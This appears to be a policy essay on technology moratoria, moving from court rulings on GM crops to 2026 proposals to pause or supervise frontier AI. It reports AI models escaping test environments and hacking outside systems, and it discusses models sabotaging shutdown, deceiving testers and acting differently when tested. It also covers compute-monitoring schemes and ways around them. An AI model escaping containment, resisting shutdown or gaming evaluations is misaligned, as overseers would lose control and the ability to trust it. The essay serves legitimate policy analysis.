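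The halt on the trials prevented nothing, because the researchers had already finished them in 2012. The broad suspension at least pushed officials to replace the regulations within about three months. In July 2016 the Supreme Court set its own decision aside because the dispute no longer had any practical effect, which left open whether the court had been right to demand proof of safety.

The issue returned to court after the government approved Golden Rice and Bt eggplant for commercial growing. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both permits, citing conflicting scientific views, and halted the crops until their developers proved them safe and showed that they had met every legal requirement. The judges treated the two crops alike, although the eggplant carries a toxin against insects and the rice carries a source of vitamin A. They did not say how much proof would be enough, so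 the halt could last as long as scientists disagreed.

Two judges of India's Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions in July 2024 about a genetically modified mustard that the government had conditionally approved in 2022. Justice B.V. Nagarathna would have canceled the approval because she thought regulators had relied too little on Indian studies of the effects on health and the environment. Justice Sanjay Karol thought the regulators had followed a proper process and that the field trials should continue under strict conditions. The judges applied the same law to the same evidence but disagreed about how closely a judge should check a regulator's work. Both told the government to write a national policy on genetically modified crops, and they sent the disagreement to the Chief Justice so that a larger group of judges could settle it.

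### Europe's moratorium on modified crops

In June 1999 five European Union governments announced that they would block approvals of new genetically modified crops until the Union had rules for labeling and tracing them. The Union never formally adopted this moratorium, its best known, and its approval system remained law. But it approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Europe's moratorium. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in the approval procedure, and found such delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined individually. It did not decide whether the crops were safe. Europe had argued that the science was uncertain and still developing. The panel replied that regulators could have dealt with uncertainty by refusing a product, approving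 it for a limited time or attaching conditions, but they had to reach a decision.

The panel also ruled against bans that six European countries had imposed on particular crops. The Union's scientists had already assessed those crops and found no unacceptable danger, and the six countries had not produced risk assessments that supported a different conclusion. The judges in Pfizer's case had similarly required governments to give scientific reasons for rejecting their scientific advisers' conclusions.

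By the time of the ruling, the European Union had adopted its labeling rules and started approving modified crops again, so the moratorium had ended roughly on the terms its supporters had set. The ruling made an undeclared halt harder to defend than an open refusal, but it did not open Europe to modified crops, because governments could still vote against them and shoppers could still refuse to buy them.

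### What decided the cases

| Halt | Who had made the decision under review | What someone had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in gasoline lead, 1976 | EPA | EPA: a significant risk | Upheld |
| California reactors, 1983 | State legislature | Utility: a conflict with federal law | Upheld |
| Antibiotics in feed, 2002 | European governments | Governments: more than conjecture | Upheld |
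| German reactors, 2016 | Parliament | Companies: an unreasonable burden | Mostly upheld, with compensation |
| Frost bacteria, 1985 | NIH, which had allowed the test | NIH: a proper environmental review | One test halted |
| Bt eggplant trials, 2015 | Agriculture officials, who had allowed them | Developers: safety | Halted, then set aside in 2016 |
| Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, 2024 | Agriculture officials, who had allowed them | Developers: safety and legal compliance | Halted |
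| Modified mustard, 2024 | Regulators, who had allowed it | Regulators: an adequate review | Judges split |
| European crop approvals, 2006 | Nobody, formally | Europe: a good reason for the delay | Ruled unlawful |

The strength of the evidence explains little about how courts ruled. Judges upheld the restrictions on both lead and virginiamycin, although the case against lead was much stronger, and they upheld Germany's nuclear exit, which required no new evidence. Courts mostly treated evidence as a minimum requirement. The woman who feared the Large Hadron Collider did not meet it, and neither did the six European countries that banned crops their own advisers had cleared.

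Who made the decision explains more of the difference between rulings. Judges gave legislatures the most freedom, as in the Kalkar case, and gave somewhat less to agencies, which had to explain their decisions. German judges said that parliament had no general duty to investigate the facts or state its reasons before passing a law. A moratorium is therefore most likely to survive a court challenge if a legislature enacts it, although a legislature can also most easily halt a technology for bad reasons.

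The burden of proof mattered most when judges were willing to overrule officials. The Philippine courts required developers to prove safety despite scientific disagreement, which made the developers likely to lose. In the benzene case, the American justices put the burden on the regulator, which lost. Neither country's judges had to decide which scientists were right.

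## Frontier AI: proposals to ban or pause development

No country had halted frontier AI development by the end of 2026, but in the United States proposals to do so had moved from open letters to bills in Congress. Much of the urgency came from incidents that summer in which several developers lost control of models they were testing.

OpenAI acknowledged that its models, which had broken into Hugging Face, had also reached four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems from test environments run by outside companies. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup connected it to the internet. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that failures in banking, air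 traffic control and other networks later in the year led people to suspect AI-powered attacks, though in some cases nobody knew the cause.

These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their models. They are weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because human mistakes made some of them possible and no lasting damage is known. Wildavsky might have called them small early errors that people learn from. Supporters of a halt would answer that each new model is more capable than the last, so the next escape may be more serious.

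### From an open letter to legislation

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No major laboratory stopped, and no government imposed one.

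In October 2025, the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Unlike the 2023 letter, which named a length of time, the statement proposed a moratorium that would end when these conditions were met, although agreement among scientists could take decades.

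In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of new AI data centers until national safeguards were in place. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would restrain development only indirectly, because developers could keep training models in existing data centers.

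On 3 September, Sanders called for an outright ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to do so. OpenAI released its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the same day.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill would ban superintelligence, impose a moratorium on advanced AI and create a licensing system to follow the moratorium.

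Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a proposed ban on building or deploying superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if it exceeded human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any such system that existed.

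The moratorium would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying three numbers: six, the number of parameters in the model, and the number of tokens it learns from. Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are words or parts of words. A model with 200 billion parameters that learned from 8.3 trillion tokens would reach the threshold:

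6 × 200 billion × 8.3 trillion ≈ 10²⁵.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same figure pose a systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that figure, so the moratorium would cover models well below the 2026 frontier. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. People could keep using models already on the market. But read literally, the rule would stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a flaw, unless the department arranged it under its duty to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

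The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Those conditions concern the government's readiness rather than how dangerous AI is. Developers could not shorten the pause by showing that their models were safe, and it could end without anyone having learned more about the danger. The suspension of gain-of-function research in 2025 had the same weakness. A president who opposed the bill could also end the pause early by quickly hiring compliant officials and issuing lax rules, while one who wanted to stop AI altogether could prolong it by leaving posts empty, since few government departments are ever fully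 staffed.

People who recklessly violated certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could lose their authorization and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve. Prison deters managers better than damages when their company could never pay for the harm, because they would face the penalty before any catastrophe happened.

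### Trouble with the definition

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had already narrowed their definition once. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That might have covered some models already on sale. The bill they introduced three weeks later covered only systems that exceed people in most domains.

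The new wording still does not specify which people a model must outperform, or on which tasks. Suppose officials tested a model on 100 tasks, and it beat the average adult on 80 of them but the best specialist on only 30. It would be superintelligent compared with the average adult but fall well short compared with specialists. The choice of tasks matters just as much, since a list full of programming problems would favor the model more than a list full of household repairs. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* similarly notes that computers have long outperformed people at specialized tasks, and that regulators would have to decide when the range of tasks had become too broad.

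Officials could not safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity, so they would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking or deceiving its testers. Casar said the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying their own functions.

This provision is the most open to attack. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors did say that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on better AI, in a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Tom's Guide reads the bill more narrowly, saying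 it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Much would depend on how capable a system had to be before officials counted a trait against it, since occasionally misleading a user takes far less capability than hiding a plot from a developer.

The computing threshold is much easier to apply, because a company can calculate how much computing it will use before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because a small model designed for biology might be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. The sponsors use this crude measure for the temporary halt and a vague one for the permanent ban. I think the reverse would be better, since officials can revise a vague rule in a temporary scheme as they learn, while a permanent ban backed by prison needs to be clear from the start.

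### Narrower bills

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, supports the Sanders bill but announced one of his own in late September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models that improve themselves recursively, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

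Other models could go ahead under licence. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties. Khanna said he had based the plan on talks with AI safety nonprofits rather than on AI executives' requests.

Khanna's ban has a clearer target than Sanders's because it names one activity, AI improving itself without human involvement, that could make AI advance faster than anyone could supervise it. He says developers cannot yet build such AI, so they would give up no existing product. But the ban would be easy to evade if one person could approve thousands of changes a day without understanding them. The agency would need a rule about how much people must check.

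The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, would apply to individual models rather than halt development generally. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after a dangerous incident, such as the model sabotaging a shutdown command or causing at least ten deaths. The bill would cover only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and bring in at least $500 million a year. It might therefore not cover an unreleased model that earned nothing, even though the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

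| Bill | What it would stop | What would end the halt | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development for now | For the pause, a fully staffed department and clear rules | In committee in both chambers |
| Human Control Over AI Act | AI that improves itself or changes its own controls | Federal safeguards and the agency's approval | Khanna announced it in September |
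| AI Kill Switch Act | A particular model after a dangerous incident | Depends on the emergency | In the House since July |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | New AI data centers | National safeguards | In the Senate since March |

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain, too, have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. British bills rarely become law without the government's support.

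### After the November elections

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times, described it as unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the House bill, then called for a pause and a ban to be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1".

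Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the bill would have to be reintroduced. Sanders has said he will revive his. It would need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House in 2026, said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. A new majority can hold hearings and votes, but it cannot enact a pause while Trump is president without the support of many Republicans.

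Voters gave only indirect support to a ban or pause on AI development. About 45 local measures on data centers were on the ballot in November, and around 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes attributes those votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. People who oppose a data center in their town may not mind if a developer trains its next model somewhere else.

### Why supporters want a halt

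Sanders's main argument, as he told reporters, is that if the developers' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. His office pointed out that the major companies had promised to stop if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. This claim was too harsh, because OpenAI and Anthropic had by then paused some of their work, but they had decided for themselves when to stop and resume. Casar said that no other industry works this way.

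Sanders has said that the experts' fears may all prove wrong, but that Congress should act anyway because so much is at stake. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, but a halt could also prevent medical discoveries. Casar expects AI to bring "medical breakthroughs" and stresses that the bill would not pause all AI. The size of the medical loss would depend on how many of those breakthroughs could come from existing models and from specialized ones below the threshold.

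Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, warns against waiting for "another warning shot". A society can wait for a warning only if it will have enough time to respond before the disaster. If AI began to improve itself quickly, there might be little time between an alarming incident and an unstoppable one. Khanna gives a similar reason for banning self-improving AI before anyone can build it, while a ban would still require little sacrifice.

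Some people at the laboratories agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. As with the scientists who turned against mirror life, their warnings carry more weight because a halt would damage their own work. But employees who sign a statement are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

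Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, and the AI researcher Katja Grace think a pause is unlikely to last too long. Their view answers the common fear that a halt on AI would become a permanent ban. Rules eventually replaced several halts on biological research, which gives this view some support. Pressure to resume would also be far stronger for AI, because some of the world's richest companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it. California's moratorium on reactors, however, has lasted half a century against the wishes of large utilities. The claim is also less reassuring if supporters win a halt strong enough to withstand pressure from the companies, because such a halt could also remain in place despite good evidence that it should end.

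### How inspectors could monitor training

A halt requires a way to tell whether developers have stopped. The usual proposal is to monitor compute, the hardware and operations used in training. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A company could reach 10²⁵ operations in 100 days with about 2,900 H100s, or in three days with 100,000.

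Training a frontier model takes much more computation. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, in a data center larger than Central Park. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, five months of training would use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the threshold in the Sanders bill. A data center that size uses as much electricity as a city and is visible from space.

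Finding a data center is easier than learning what its chips are doing, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. A model's weights change constantly during training but stay the same when it runs for customers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory. Inspectors could compare the records over time and rerun a sample of the work to check that the company had reported it honestly.

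In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, drafted a treaty based on such methods. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an owner below the limit could not secretly train a large model in a reasonable time.

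The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This part would be much harder for inspectors to enforce, because a few people can work out a better training method without a large building or unusual electricity use. These restrictions would also require governments to limit what scientists may study and publish, which most democracies would resist. MIRI's researchers accepted that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

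### Chips that cannot train new models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a proposal for a "hardwired" pause. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones.

Training and inference differ enough to make inference-only chips plausible. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token. Training takes those two plus about four more to calculate how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, said that inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also set the chips to run only approved models that had passed safety tests. An AI system trying to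 train its successor on these chips would face the same obstacle as a human engineer.

Fithian, another of the authors, relies on the unusual concentration of the chip industry. One Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes the precision optics for those machines. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. The plan has several other requirements:

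- The United States and China must both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has done so.
- Authorities must find and register the vast majority of existing training chips.
- Inspectors must keep those chips from training until inference-only chips replace them.
- Engineers must finish developing the verification tools, which Fithian says will probably take some time.

He expects companies to register their chips because they already report such expensive equipment to tax authorities to claim deductions. This would work well for companies that want the deduction but less well for a government or intelligence agency, which pays no tax. Suppose there were 20 million training chips in the world and the registry found 99% of them. The missing 1% would be 200,000 chips, twice as many as Fithian thinks OpenAI needed for Astra. The owner would still have to gather and power them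 without being noticed. The registry could therefore be imperfect, as long as it did not miss any large group of chips.

The economic cost of a pause would depend on how much people can still gain from existing models. Chipmakers would lose the market for training chips but keep a large market for inference. Hospitals and companies could keep finding uses for the models they had. If new models would otherwise have added one percentage point a year to economic growth, the pause would leave incomes about a tenth lower after ten years. Some safety research also requires training models, for example to test whether a new method makes them more honest, so the pause would need monitored laboratories where that work could continue.

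The hardware would make the pause slow to reverse. If officials decided after three years that the pause had been a mistake, manufacturers would still have to design, produce and install new training chips. The delay would slow a government that later decided to cheat, but it also weakens Miotti and Grace's assurance that a pause would not last too long.

### What a halt on training would miss

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need fewer than 10²⁵ in under four years and fewer than 10²⁴ in about six. A fixed compute limit would then no longer prevent people from building something like Astra.

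Progress would probably slow during a halt, because researchers find many of these improvements by running large experiments. Sanders's bill lets the secretary lower the threshold every year, but a lower threshold would cover many more companies and universities, and eventually ordinary computers. A halt based on compute can therefore delay AI development for some years, but not indefinitely.

A moratorium on training would also leave existing models in use. The escapes of 2026 involved already-trained models, which a moratorium would not have removed. People can also make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools, letting it work longer on each problem or running many copies together. Approved-model chips would help, but only after they replaced the chips in use today.

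Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can download and alter them, and no government can recall the copies. Fine-tuning one to remove its safeguards takes so little compute that a small company could do it without exceeding any of the proposed limits. According to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, Khanna told a December hearing that attackers were already using Chinese open-weight models to automate attacks, and that these models had far fewer safeguards than American ones.

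### Rivalry with China

The most common argument against a halt is that China would continue. Between 2023 and the start of 2026, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. If American developers stopped for two years and Chinese developers kept up their pace, China would be almost a year and a half ahead when the Americans resumed.

But Chinese developers might not keep up that pace. They have benefited from copying American methods and learning from American models, and would have less to copy during a pause. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. He also thinks the United States and its allies could restrict access to chipmaking equipment to slow a country that refused to stop, although a pause would be much easier if that country agreed. If the United States alone paused for a few months, it would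 probably keep some of its lead. It could lose all of it over ten years, but Holliday says the hardwired plan studies only a pause that both countries want.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and would rather slow development under supervision. He argues that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He also expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within a decade. On that view, even a pause that everyone obeyed would lead to many deaths by delaying treatments. Anthropic has a great deal to lose from a halt, but his argument can be judged separately from his motives. It is most convincing against a long pause by one country and much less convincing against an agreement that both sides could verify.

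Whether such an agreement is possible depends on whether each government would rather pause jointly or win the race. If both prefer a joint pause, mistrust is the main obstacle, and good verification could remove it. If either would rather win, proof that the other side has stopped makes racing more attractive, so the agreement would also need penalties. Trump has spoken as if winning came first. He told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

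China's government has called for international cooperation on AI while promoting the technology across its economy, and it has not offered to stop training frontier models. Congressman Ro Khanna thinks it would accept a ban on self-improving AI out of self-interest. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that he said in an interview that such systems were a bigger risk to China because its society is more closed. That is plausible, since a government that tightly controls information would not welcome an AI system it could not control. But it could still believe that falling behind in AI would be worse.

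Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to begin a dialogue on the risks of AI. Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control, and points out that President Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's sites. But it came more than 40 years after the first atomic bombs. By then both countries had large arsenals and neither expected to win a nuclear war, whereas American leaders in 2026 still thought they could win the AI race.

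By December Khanna had concluded that a comprehensive treaty would not happen soon with Trump in the White House. He still wanted a verified global pause on self-improving AI and on AI that exceeds human capabilities. He proposed that the two countries work on narrower problems in the meantime, starting with internet security.

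## Frontier AI: proposals to continue under supervision

At the end of 2026, most AI law let frontier development continue as long as developers explained how they were managing its dangers. After that summer's incidents, some legislators and developers proposed giving officials outside the company the power to stop a model.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. A developer whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

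The Commission's power is mainly over the European market, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. The Commission could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it could hardly stop a laboratory in California from training one and using it internally. Developers that signed the Union's voluntary code of practice promise to set criteria for acceptable risk and to use them to decide whether to continue developing a model. But the companies write the criteria themselves, and Meta refused to sign.

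US states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes both, along with Illinois' SB 315, as transparency measures that Anthropic supported.

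New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. A state official who reads an alarming report can therefore seek a fine if the developer has broken the rules, but cannot block the model. Companies can also treat the published plan as a formality. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own.

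On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of fixing problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies need not use the same auditor or tests, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. According to the accord's text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

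| Measure | Status at the end of 2026 | Can officials use it to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, on the European market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, it requires disclosure and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, it requires disclosure and incident reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Enacted | No, it requires disclosure |
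| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | No, the companies police themselves |

In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an executive order that month asked developers for 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The administration later drew up a framework for reviewing models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Under such a system, developers may need official approval without knowing what they must show to get it.

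### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They first released a discussion draft that was much broader than the FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July, and it went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

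The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. All developers of these models would have to publish a report on each new one. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private assessor. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

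These assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions were acceptable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptability by comparing expected benefits with catastrophic risks. A model that would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion accident would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. But if the accident were human extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion by the method American agencies use for single deaths, the model would fail at any chance above one in 800,000. The assessor would have to pass or fail the model without a reliable estimate of that chance.

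The bill's emergency power is easier to apply. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it:

- A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts.
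- Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions hold.

An order would normally also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not evade the order by training a near copy. The result is a moratorium on one model, with conditions for ending it and the burden of proof on the government.

The bill defines "imminent", a word that could severely limit this power, to include a catastrophic risk that is already present. Officials might therefore be able to act against a model that is dangerous today even if the harm would come later. A developer would surely contest that reading.

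Under the bill, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so as training became more efficient, new models could be as capable as those the bill covers and still fall below the threshold. Licensed assessors would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so they would have less reason to be careful.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would displace closely related state laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* objects to giving up the state laws for a federal version that might not survive review. It also criticizes the sponsors for dropping their earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee could report a danger to the government but might then lose their job.

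Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, so the FRONTIER Act's bipartisan support may matter more than its details. Senate negotiators have worked on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

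### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic has proposed three versions of federal regulation in six months. In June it wanted an agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation officials can ground an aircraft. In October it circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could act. The department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the draft would have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model.

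On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out a stronger plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the danger depends on how people build AI, so the industry should slow down enough to build it safely. He proposes five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe in detail:

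1. Developers must assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers must examine the models, and officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, as supervisors do in banks.
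4. A developer must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Officials can block a model that passes a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The 60- to 90-day wait would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. If each model could build its successor in 30 days, a company could go through 12 generations in a year. With a 90-day wait before each new model could start work on the next, the company could complete only three, and people would have time to study each one.

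The 90-day wait would slow the industry much less while people and older models still do most of the development work, because they could continue developing the next model and the developer would lose only the newest model's extra help. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said progress could still accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

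Principle 5 could be stronger than the others, because it would let officials halt training until safety caught up. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, which would hold back even a developer with excellent precautions. But he would leave a qualified agency to set the thresholds and suggests no values himself. Depending on the values the agency chose, the rule could halt all frontier training or never apply to anyone.

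### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has called for developers to present a safety case before a training run continues. The British nuclear and offshore industries use safety cases for plants whose behavior engineers understand fairly well. An AI developer would have to make a similar argument about a model that is still changing.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways a developer could argue that a model is safe. The simplest is to show that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. For example, testers might give it a series of hacking tasks, with every tool and hint they could think of, and find that it failed even the easy ones. Once a model can do such tasks, the developer has to argue that its controls would stop the model from causing a catastrophe, or that the model would behave well without them. Both claims are harder to test, because a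 capable model might recognize a test and behave differently in real use.

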